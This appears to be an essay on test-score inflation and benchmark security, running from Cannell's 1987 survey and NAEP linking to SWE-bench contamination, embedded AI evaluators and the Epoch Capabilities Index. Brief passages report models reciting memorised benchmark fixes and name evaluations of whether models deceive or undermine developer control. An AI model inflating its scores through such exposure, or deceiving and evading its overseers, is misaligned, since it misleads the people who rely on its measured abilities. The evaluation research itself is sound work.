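*Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (Cannell, 1987) reported that all 50 states scored above the national average. John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, wondered how pupils in some of the country's poorest counties could be above average, so he spent $11,000 of his own money surveying the other states.

Cannell's title slightly overstates his findings. *Normed Tests Skewed To Find Most Pupils 'Above Average'* (Rothman, 1987) reports that all 32 states that tested pupils statewide were above average. For the other 18, Cannell had results from only some districts. Most of these districts were also above average, but a few large ones, including Detroit and Chicago, were below.

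When a test is scored against old norms, most pupils can be above average. Publishers said that they re-normed their tests every five to seven years and that pupils had really improved since the last norming. Cannell thought the publishers had set the norms too low to begin with, because superintendents prefer to buy tests that show good results.

Old norms alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. Cannell estimated that 70% of pupils scored above the national average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil was about 0.52 standard deviations above the norming sample's average, or nearly eight IQ points. At the usual drift of three IQ points a decade, norms set seven years earlier would put only about 56% of pupils above average. School achievement can rise faster than IQ, but Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990) found that states and districts reported larger gains than those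 on the National Assessment, a secure federal test. In *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?*, Shepard cites that comparison as evidence of inflated scores.

Cannell wanted publishers to set new norms every year. Education officials objected that this would cost millions and hide any real progress. One of them, Chester Finn, said that if you redefine the pound every time you gain weight, you will always weigh the same.

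Researchers still disagreed about why scores were inflated. In a second report in 1989, Cannell blamed cheating by educators and lax security, and Phelps agrees. School districts bought the tests off the shelf and gave them without outside supervision. They could show teachers the questions, allow extra time, reuse the same form every year and score the tests themselves. Shepard, who worked with Linn and Koretz, thought the inflation came mostly from teachers giving pupils extensive practice with the kinds of question on the test, in exactly the same format, rather than from blatant cheating.

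Phelps tried to settle the matter with Cannell's data. His rough measure of inflation was the number of percentage points by which a state exceeded the national midpoint, adjusted for the state's results on the National Assessment.

| States | Number of states | Average inflation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Lax security | 12 | 10.6 |
| Tight security | 6 | 8.9 |
| Same questions reused | 9 | 10.0 |
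| Questions rotated | 12 | 9.3 |
| High-stakes test in the state | 13 | 11.4 |
| No high-stakes test | 12 | 8.2 |

The differences for security and rotation are in the direction Phelps expects, but they are small. The largest difference in the table supports his opponents, who blame the pressure of high-stakes testing. Phelps dismisses it because it isn't statistically significant, but by that standard he can't rely much on smaller differences between similar numbers of states.

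He also cites a review by Becker, which found that coaching for the SAT, a college admissions test, raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics. But commercial courses are short, while 68% of teachers in high-stakes districts said in a survey Shepard cites that they prepared pupils for tests regularly throughout the school year.

Teaching to the test has the better evidence, because Koretz and colleagues found gaps on unfamiliar tests but not on new questions in the familiar format. They studied only one district, though, and lax security elsewhere may have made narrow teaching easier, since teachers can prepare pupils much more precisely for a test they have read.

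### How publishers protect human tests

Test security rules have several origins, some older than both cases. After the Kaplan affair, ETS said it used enough question pools that a team of memorisers could not compromise the test, although FairTest noted that no outsider had checked this. Phelps reports that since Cannell's time, state agencies rather than school districts have increasingly run the tests that matter. Outside supervision gives a school fewer chances to see the questions early or bend the rules during the test.

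Clinical tests need different protection because the same items stay in use for a decade or more. Publishers sell the Wechsler tests only to qualified professionals, who must keep the materials secure. U.S. copyright law also lets publishers register a secure test without putting its questions on public record. Copyright was the only claim that survived in ETS's suit against Kaplan.

Professional rules cover the people who give the tests. The main American professional bodies jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which grew to 264 standards in the 1999 edition. Courts treat them almost as law, according to Phelps. The American Psychological Association's ethics code tells psychologists not to base decisions on obsolete tests, but it doesn't specify when a test becomes obsolete.

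Disclosure laws work against test security. California in 1978 and New York in 1979 gave test-takers a right to see their corrected answers, and New York later extended some of its rules to adaptive tests. FairTest argues that if some people can get hold of old questions, everyone should have equal access to them. Disclosure also lets outsiders find mistakes. But publishers have to replace the questions they disclose, which is much easier for a paper test that uses new questions at every sitting than for a test that draws on the same pool every day.

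### Private and refreshed benchmarks

Benchmark designers use versions of most of these protections. Some keep their test sets private, as ETS does with its question pools, although the small survey by Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks saturate more slowly. Others run hosted evaluations, keeping the questions and answers on their own computers while developers submit a model or its answers for scoring.

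Designers who publish their questions can add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters placed in every file of the benchmark. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This works only if developers look for the string, and it fails when somebody copies a question to another website without it.

Another approach is to keep taking questions from new sources. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each was published, so evaluators can test a model using only problems newer than its training data. These benchmarks resemble the paper GRE, which had new questions at every sitting. Competitions supply new problems at little expense to the benchmark designers, but the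 designers can't control how hard the problems are, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

Unsolved research problems are even more secure, because no answer exists to leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems comes with verifiers, programs that check a proposed solution. Epoch AI charges for access to the verifiers and promises everyone the same terms. The fees help pay for new problems to replace solved ones.

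### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

When a benchmark has leaked too widely to repair, the remaining option is to stop using it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests it can't see.

Some of those tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and published 500 of the tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark mattered for safety because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the "Medium" level for autonomy in the company's risk framework.

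Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. Engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description did not mention.

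That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them as written, a model could fairly score at most about 84%, three points above the best result at the time.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter. Flawed tests made the benchmark more vulnerable to leaks, because a model that had memorized the original fix could pass tests that a good programmer would fail.

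OpenAI then looked for leaks in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It had GPT-5 question each model about each task for up to 15 turns, and used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

These examples are convincing evidence of exposure, but OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model had memorized. Its conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark is plausible but unmeasured. A fresh form of the test could have shown how many points the leak added to the scores.

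Retiring a public benchmark also has limited effect. The publisher of an IQ test can stop selling an old edition, but anyone can still download SWE-bench Verified and advertise a score on it. OpenAI could only ask other developers to stop using it. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but keeps a page for it, *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that advice too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and software engineers in a second review judged 34.1% to be broken.

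Even on the lower estimate of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so at least 7.7 of the 80.3 points must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so loose that incomplete solutions could pass. A model may also have guessed or remembered what other faulty tests required. OpenAI had found some leaked tasks in SWE-bench Pro, though far fewer than in its predecessor.

Both benchmarks took their tasks from the history of existing software projects, where the descriptions and tests were not written to evaluate models. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks for that purpose. That should reduce both leaks and unfair tests, but it is expensive, and the organisations with the most money to pay for it are the ones whose models will be tested.

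### Who could see FrontierMath's problems

FrontierMath had already shown that a developer who pays for a benchmark can get access to its answers. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to produce 300 mathematics problems and owned them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a separate set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

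Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI later said it should have been more open with contributors, and promised that in future it would disclose funding and access from the start.

Epoch AI also said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems, in a statement quoted in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. ETS probably would not have let Kaplan, a test-preparation company, own the GRE in return for a spoken promise not to teach from it. Even if OpenAI kept its word, seeing the problems could have helped it in other ways, such as choosing which kinds of mathematics to train on.

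GPT-5.4 Pro's results on Tier 4 gave no sign that OpenAI had benefited from its access to the benchmark, but that check was possible only because Epoch AI had held back some problems. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, so rival developers still have no equivalent.

Secrecy also made errors harder to catch. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it had to address errors in 42% of the problems. A public benchmark can have just as many errors, as SWE-bench Pro did, but thousands of users can notice them, while only the few people with access can check a private one.

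### Where the rules stop working

A person can take a secret test in a supervised room and leave without a copy of the questions. Most leading AI models run only on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there. The developer then has a copy of every question, whether or not anyone there reads it. The developer doesn't receive the answers, but experts or a later model may be able to work them out.

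The first time evaluators run a private test on a closed model, they expose the questions to its developer. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, but the evaluators usually can't check. They can avoid this problem with open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines.

Rotating the questions also protects AI benchmarks less than it protected the GRE. ETS reduced the damage from each leak by showing each question to fewer people, because someone who remembers a question can tell only a limited number of others. But if one conversation containing a test question enters a model's training data, every copy of that model has trained on it, and the developer may reuse the data for the next model.

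The rules also depend on different people teaching, taking and running a test. But an AI developer decides what its model learns, often runs the tests itself and chooses which results to publish. With SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI also selected the tasks, and its own risk framework included the ability they measured. The school districts in Cannell's survey had a similar conflict of interest, but they bought their tests from somebody else.

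American schools dealt with this partly by giving more of the testing to outside agencies. Outside evaluators of AI have to protect their questions from thieves as well as from developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

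### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. The company said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

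METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers about the removals and which conclusions they affected. Readers therefore know how far they have to rely on METR's judgement, but they can't check it themselves.

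In September, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good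 Evaluators* (2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

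GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published before either programme began, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI's pilots are short by that standard. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Its subject is well chosen, though, because it has someone other than the developer check the tests themselves. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour in OpenAI's own models.

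None of the four organisations at OpenAI has the job of checking whether benchmark questions have leaked into training. People inside a company are best placed to check, because they could search the training data for the questions instead of inferring a leak from scores or recited answers. Apollo will have access to some of the training data, but for a different purpose. An evaluator who ran such a search would also need to keep the questions out of the company's records, or the search itself could leak them.

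## Linking old and new tests on one scale

When a test leaks or becomes too easy, its publisher has to write new questions, which are never exactly as hard as the old ones. Linking puts results from both tests on one scale. It requires something the two tests have in common and a model of how ability and difficulty together produce an answer.

### Ability and difficulty in the same units

Item response theory supplies the model. In a widely used version, the chance that someone answers an item correctly is

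P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger takers from weaker ones. Ability and difficulty have the same units. When they are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%. If a = 1, a taker whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a taker two units above has an 88% chance. If a = 2, a taker only one unit above has an 88% chance. The Rasch model is the special case in which every item has the same discrimination.

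Because a program estimates abilities and difficulties together, its estimate of someone's ability accounts for how hard the questions were. With a = 1, a person who correctly answers half of a set of items with b = 2 has an estimated ability of about 2, while a person who correctly answers 80% of a set with b = 0 has an estimated ability of only about 1.4.

As with the Rasch model, analysts can use the answers to estimate only the gaps between abilities and difficulties. They therefore have to choose where to put zero, and often put it at the average ability of the group they tested. The average pupil of 1995 and the average pupil of 2025 would then both score zero, much as both would get an IQ of 100 on the norms for their own year.

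### Five anchors, two of them leaked

Anchor items are questions that appear in both editions of a test. Suppose an old group and a new group take different editions that share five anchors, and a = 1 for every item.

| Anchor | Difficulty for the old group | Difficulty for the new group | Difficulty for the new group if B and D leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.7 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.7 | −2.2 |
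| C | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| E | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

Zero on each scale is the average ability of that scale's group. The anchors are the same questions for both groups, so if they look 0.8 units easier on the new scale, its zero must be 0.8 units higher, which means the new group is 0.8 units more able on average. Adding 0.8 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale converts it to the old one.

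Now suppose that B and D leaked and look 1.5 units easier than they should. For someone whose ability matches an item's difficulty, this raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 82%. The average difficulty of the anchors falls to −0.9, and the new group's apparent gain grows from 0.8 to 1.4.

The same conversion applies to everyone who takes the new edition, so even people who never saw the leaked questions get the extra 0.6 units. If one unit is a standard deviation, 0.6 units is nine IQ points, or three decades of drift at the standard rate.

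Analysts can catch this by looking at each anchor separately. Here three anchors became 0.8 units easier and two became 2.3 units easier, so the median shift is still the correct 0.8. But if a third anchor had leaked, the median would be 2.3 and the two sound anchors would look like the faulty ones. Real estimates are also noisy, which makes a small leak hard to spot.

An anchor can become easier without leaking. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a question about acid rain from the federal National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). It appeared in four science assessments between 1978 and 1988 and became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news. NAEP's analysts exclude items whose estimated difficulty or discrimination changes a lot. But pupils may really have learned some of the science, so excluding every item that becomes easier would hide progress.

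### Why anchors wear out

An anchor question can link two editions only if the publisher uses it in both, and each use gives more people a chance to remember, copy or teach it. Keeping more questions secret reduces this risk, but the public then sees less of what the test measures.

NAEP ran into this problem early. It released about half of its first mathematics questions after the 1972–73 assessment and reused the rest five years later (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). It then released about a third of the questions from the second assessment. NAEP never reused released questions, so the supply of secure questions from the early years kept shrinking. This was one of the main reasons for a redesign in the 1980s.

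Using fewer anchors exposes fewer questions, but Kolen explains that the anchors should represent the content of the whole test. Five algebra questions can't reliably link two tests that also cover geometry and statistics. Randomly assigning pupils to the old or new edition removes the need for anchors, because the two groups then have the same average ability, apart from chance. However, this method requires giving the entire old edition again.

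### The reading scores that fell in 1986

Even a secure anchor can fail if the rest of the test changes. NAEP's 1986 reading results showed steep falls from 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. Officials thought the falls were too large to be real and delayed the report.

*Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) attributes the apparent drop partly to changes in the order and context of the questions. For example, the same question may be harder after a long passage than at the start of a booklet. If analysts assume that its difficulty hasn't changed, they will conclude that pupils have got worse.

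Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reported that a panel of 15 experts also named two other possible causes, a test date 22 days earlier and more background questions for pupils. The 1984 scores may also have been unusually high. Stricter graduation requirements might have led more weak students to drop out, which would have raised the average among the 17-year-olds still in school.

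One panel member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought the fall was real and partly blamed a move away from phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast. This is a good argument against a steep fall within two years, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to find out. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that the new analysis attributed most of the drop to the changed context. The analysis still found a slight decline at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, followed by a recovery to the 1984 level. The investigators admitted that they did not fully understand the results. Their rule for the future was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also advised NAEP to use new questions for long-range trends only after those questions had appeared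 in two assessments in a row.

NAEP followed the rule by keeping one assessment almost frozen, with the same booklets and procedures, while letting its main assessment change with the curriculum. But a frozen test goes out of date. The 1970 objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule, and the science part of the frozen assessment ended after 1999 because its content was too old.

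When NAEP had to modernise the frozen assessment's procedures in 2004, it ran the old and new versions in parallel. The results differed by only a few points, and Haertel reports that the trend line remained intact. The parallel run is probably the most useful lesson for benchmark designers, who can't avoid changing the measure but can keep the old version running long enough to find out how the change affects scores.

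### The SAT's new centre

A publisher may also want to change the numbers on the scale. The College Board fixed the scale of the SAT in the early 1940s, with an average of 500. As Kolen notes, the SAT uses different questions each time and adjusts scores for small differences in difficulty, so the same score should mean the same thing from one form to the next. But a much broader group of students later took the test, and by the early 1990s the average was about 425 in the verbal section and 480 in mathematics. Few people reading the scores would have guessed that a student with 450 in both sections was above average in verbal and below average in mathematics.

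In April 1995 the College Board recentred the SAT scale so that 1990 graduates would average about 500 in both sections. A typical verbal score rose by about 75 points without any improvement in students' reading. The College Board published tables for converting old scores to new ones, so colleges could still compare applicants tested before and after the change. The conversion lost some detail only at the top, where several old verbal scores all became 800.

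The SAT's 1995 recentring resembles the re-norming of an IQ test, because both change the comparison group. Readers can still follow a trend across such a change if they have a published conversion between old and new scores. Without the conversion, the 1995 SAT results would have looked like a sudden, large improvement in American education.

### Using models as anchors

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, applies the same ideas to AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, in work that Google DeepMind funded. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were one item:

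expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which serves as its discrimination parameter. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The ECI links different benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them, whereas human testing usually relies on different people answering the same questions. Suppose a 2024 model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 50% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The model's capability is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and equal to the new one's, so the new benchmark is two units harder. If a 2026 model is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 73%, it is one unit more capable than the 2024 model, and we would expect it to score about 95% on the old benchmark.

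This largely avoids the dilemma of reusing anchors, because taking a test doesn't change a saved model.

Old models become useless as anchors on the newest tests because they fail almost every question. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath. Comparing the oldest models with the newest therefore takes a chain of overlapping benchmarks, and the error can grow with every link. Companies also retire old models, and outsiders can't run a retired model on a new benchmark unless its weights are public.

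*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, adapts Epoch AI's method and sets a single agent, Kimi K2.7 running in one particular piece of software, at 0 on its scale. Ten points correspond to one unit in the formula above, so an agent ten points above a task's difficulty should pass it about 73% of the time. The index is closer to ordinary item response theory than the ECI is, because it uses results on individual tasks.

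### What the index assumes

The ECI's biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they adopted it to see how well the simplest version would work. Some Anthropic models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

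The choice of benchmarks can therefore decide which model comes first. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164, so an index with more coding tests might have reversed the overall order. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark in two would also nearly double its weight, because they use average scores instead of answers to individual questions.

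Despite this, the index predicts results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation between models on average. It also correlated strongly with METR's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted this relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where the index explained 85% of the variation. These results are good evidence that the index measures something broader than any one test, but weaker evidence about usefulness outside tests, because a developer that trains heavily on test-like tasks could raise both the index and the time horizon.

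Another assumption is that a benchmark's difficulty stays the same for every generation of models. A leak breaks this assumption and can distort the link as well as individual scores. Suppose the 2024 model in the example would have scored only 73% on the old benchmark without a leak. The new benchmark is then one unit harder than the old one, but the link puts the difference at two units. Every later model that takes only the new benchmark is rated one unit too high relative to models from before the leak, even if it has never seen a leaked question. With dozens of benchmarks, the error would be smaller, unless many of them had leaked in the same period.

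Epoch AI warns that developers can inflate their scores by optimising for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, open models are further behind closed ones than their index scores indicate.

New benchmarks cause a different error. When nearly every model fails, the scores give little information about how far the benchmark is beyond the models' abilities. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are probably too high. These estimates should improve once some models start to succeed, so a benchmark's difficulty is least certain when it is new.

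### Faster progress, or a bend in the scale?

A linked scale that covers several years lets researchers measure whether progress has sped up, which a single benchmark can't show if it saturates within a year. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Ho and colleagues had also found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 of their original units a year.

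In the paper's own test, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in artificial data that contained none. The method is useful for flagging a possible acceleration, but its results need support from other evidence.

More basically, whether a gain counts as steady on this scale depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. Epoch AI calls the scale linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. No test can confirm this directly, because nobody has an independent measure of capability. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale and leave the order of the models almost unchanged. The order is therefore more trustworthy than a claim that one year's gain was twice the previous year's, especially when the two gains come from different benchmarks.

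### The 2026 revision

Epoch AI originally estimated the index by least squares, a standard way of fitting a curve to data. It has since switched to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each AI model and benchmark. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the switch, better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI models.

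Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that, after fitting the statistical model, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale needs two fixed points because its zero and the size of its unit are both arbitrary. These two models have no margin of error by definition, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which puts it 1.2 times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

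A benchmark's slope determines how long it can help place new models. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes more sharply between models near that difficulty, but it stops distinguishing between them sooner as models improve. For a model at 174 points, the formula predicts a score of more than 99% on ARC-AGI and about 91% on WeirdML.

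Such high scores add little information about a model's ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this with a simplified model of the ECI, in which a score of 50% on FrontierMath's private Tier 4 problems places an AI model at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, and a score of 95% places it at 176, give or take 4. The ECI itself includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for the range of possible scores.

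Perfect scores are a problem because no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100% in the formula, and the new statistical model can't handle a score of exactly 100% either. Epoch AI therefore replaces 100% with 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) objected in November that this choice affects the results. It might, because under the formula an expected score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI corresponds to a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to about 22 points. A model's other scores limit the effect on its ECI, but the choice matters most for the best models, which get perfect scores most often. It would matter less if Epoch AI dropped a benchmark once the leading models had nearly reached its ceiling.

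A new fit can also change old scores. Epoch AI says values may shift slightly even for models with no new results, because it estimates everything together. It may also revisit the two fixed points, although the rough plan in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* was to try to keep them. Moving them would be like recentring the SAT, and one published formula could convert every score. A refit may raise one model's score and lower another's, so no single formula can undo it. Anyone who cites an ECI score should give its date, and anyone studying a trend should take all the scores from the same fit.

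### Indices that fall while models improve

Some indices skip the linking and publish a weighted average of benchmark scores. The best-known comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The top score on its index fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, even though the leading models had improved, because the company had replaced easy benchmarks with harder ones.

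Replacing a benchmark with a harder one can lower an index even when models improve. Suppose a model scores 90%, 80% and 70% on three benchmarks, so its index, the average, is 80. The publisher then replaces the first benchmark with a harder one, on which the model would score 30%. A year later, a better model scores 45% on the hard benchmark and 85% and 75% on the other two. Its index is 68, 12 points lower than the older model's published index, although it does better on all three current benchmarks.

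Replacing a saturated benchmark is still sensible, and it does not affect rankings within one version of the index as long as every model in the table takes the same tests. The problem arises when someone joins the two versions in one graph.

The publisher could prevent this by scoring a set of models on both versions and publishing the results side by side, as NAEP did in 2004. A usable conversion needs models at many levels of ability, because the size of the drop varies with ability. In the example, the older model falls from 80 on the old version to 60 on the new one, but a weak model that gets 20% on the easy benchmark and 0% on the hard one loses less than 7 points.

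### How many models a link needs

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how well public results support such conversions. The audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, up to 12 August 2026. Costa chose the systems specifically for the audit, so they are not a representative sample.

One comparison used the seven systems that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time horizon. Costa put the results on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a doubling, and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that the same multiplier converts old results to new ones for every model. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39.

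A slope of 1.21 makes progress look faster on the new version. If one model's horizon is eight times another's on the old version, it is about twelve times as long on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one, with the same models. A forecaster who joined old results to new ones without converting them could mistake part of this difference for an acceleration.

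The second comparison used six systems that had taken both MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The slope depended on how Costa expressed the scores. It was 0.98 on the log-odds scale used in item response theory, 1.31 for percentages and 1.98 for the logarithms of the percentages. So the same results could support a constant correction or rule it out. The log-odds scale is the more natural choice because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, but that doesn't prove it is the right one. The two benchmarks also differ in content, so they may not measure quite the same ability on any scale.

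Six or seven systems are too few to show whether the slope is right. Costa calculates that a comparison this small has an 80% chance of detecting an error in the slope only if the error is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% error would take roughly 23 to 31 systems that had taken both versions, if their scores were as noisy and as similar to one another as those of the present systems. Choosing systems from the whole range of ability would reduce the number, because widely spaced points give a more precise estimate of the slope. The calculation treats the old scores as free of error, which they are not, so the published interval is probably too narrow.

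The ECI includes many more models, but each link between benchmarks may not rely on many more. Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible combinations and about 35 models per benchmark. If the gaps were random, two benchmarks would share only about seven models, as many as Costa had for METR. The ECI also links benchmarks indirectly through others and gives each its own slope, so it can handle the kind of stretching that Costa found. But the average doesn't show which links are weak, and item response models can become unstable when they are fitted to few or closely related AI models.

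Kolen distinguishes equating from weaker forms of linking. Two forms of the SAT follow the same detailed plan, so after equating, a college can treat their scores as interchangeable. Tests with different content can share a scale, but the conversion depends on who took them and may not hold a few years later. Checking whether it still holds requires repeating the study. The ECI combines mathematics, coding and other skills, so it is a link of the weaker kind. A link between coding and mathematics scores that holds for the models of 2024 could fail for those of 2026 if developers have put more effort into one than the other.

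Costa recommends planned anchor panels, in which a fixed set of systems or questions from across the ability range appears in each new version of a benchmark. One design that recurs in the audit's literature review is a panel of open-weight models that researchers test repeatedly. Anyone could keep copies of those models and run them on each new version, even a private one. METR's results in the audit don't allow this, because all 26 systems with a time horizon are closed.

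An open-weight panel would cover the top of the scale less well, since the best closed models are some months ahead. Benchmark designers would need the developers of those closed models to keep old versions available, at least until enough newer systems had scores on both the old and new tests.

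## Adaptive testing and limits on item reuse

Once every question has a difficulty on a common scale, two people can answer different questions and still get comparable scores. A computer can therefore choose questions to suit each person, which is called adaptive testing. The GRE whose questions Kaplan's employees memorised in 1994 worked this way. Researchers have recently tried the method on AI models, mainly to make testing cheaper. Adaptive testing also has rules that limit how often each question appears, which could help keep a benchmark secret for longer.

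### Choosing each question in turn

The computer starts by setting its estimate of the taker's ability to the average. It gives the question that provides the most information at that level, scores the answer, updates the estimate and chooses the next question in the same way. It stops after a set number of questions, or once the estimate is precise enough.

In the item response model from the previous section, a question's information is

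information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here a is the question's discrimination and P is the chance that this taker answers it correctly. Questions are again most informative when P is 50%. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

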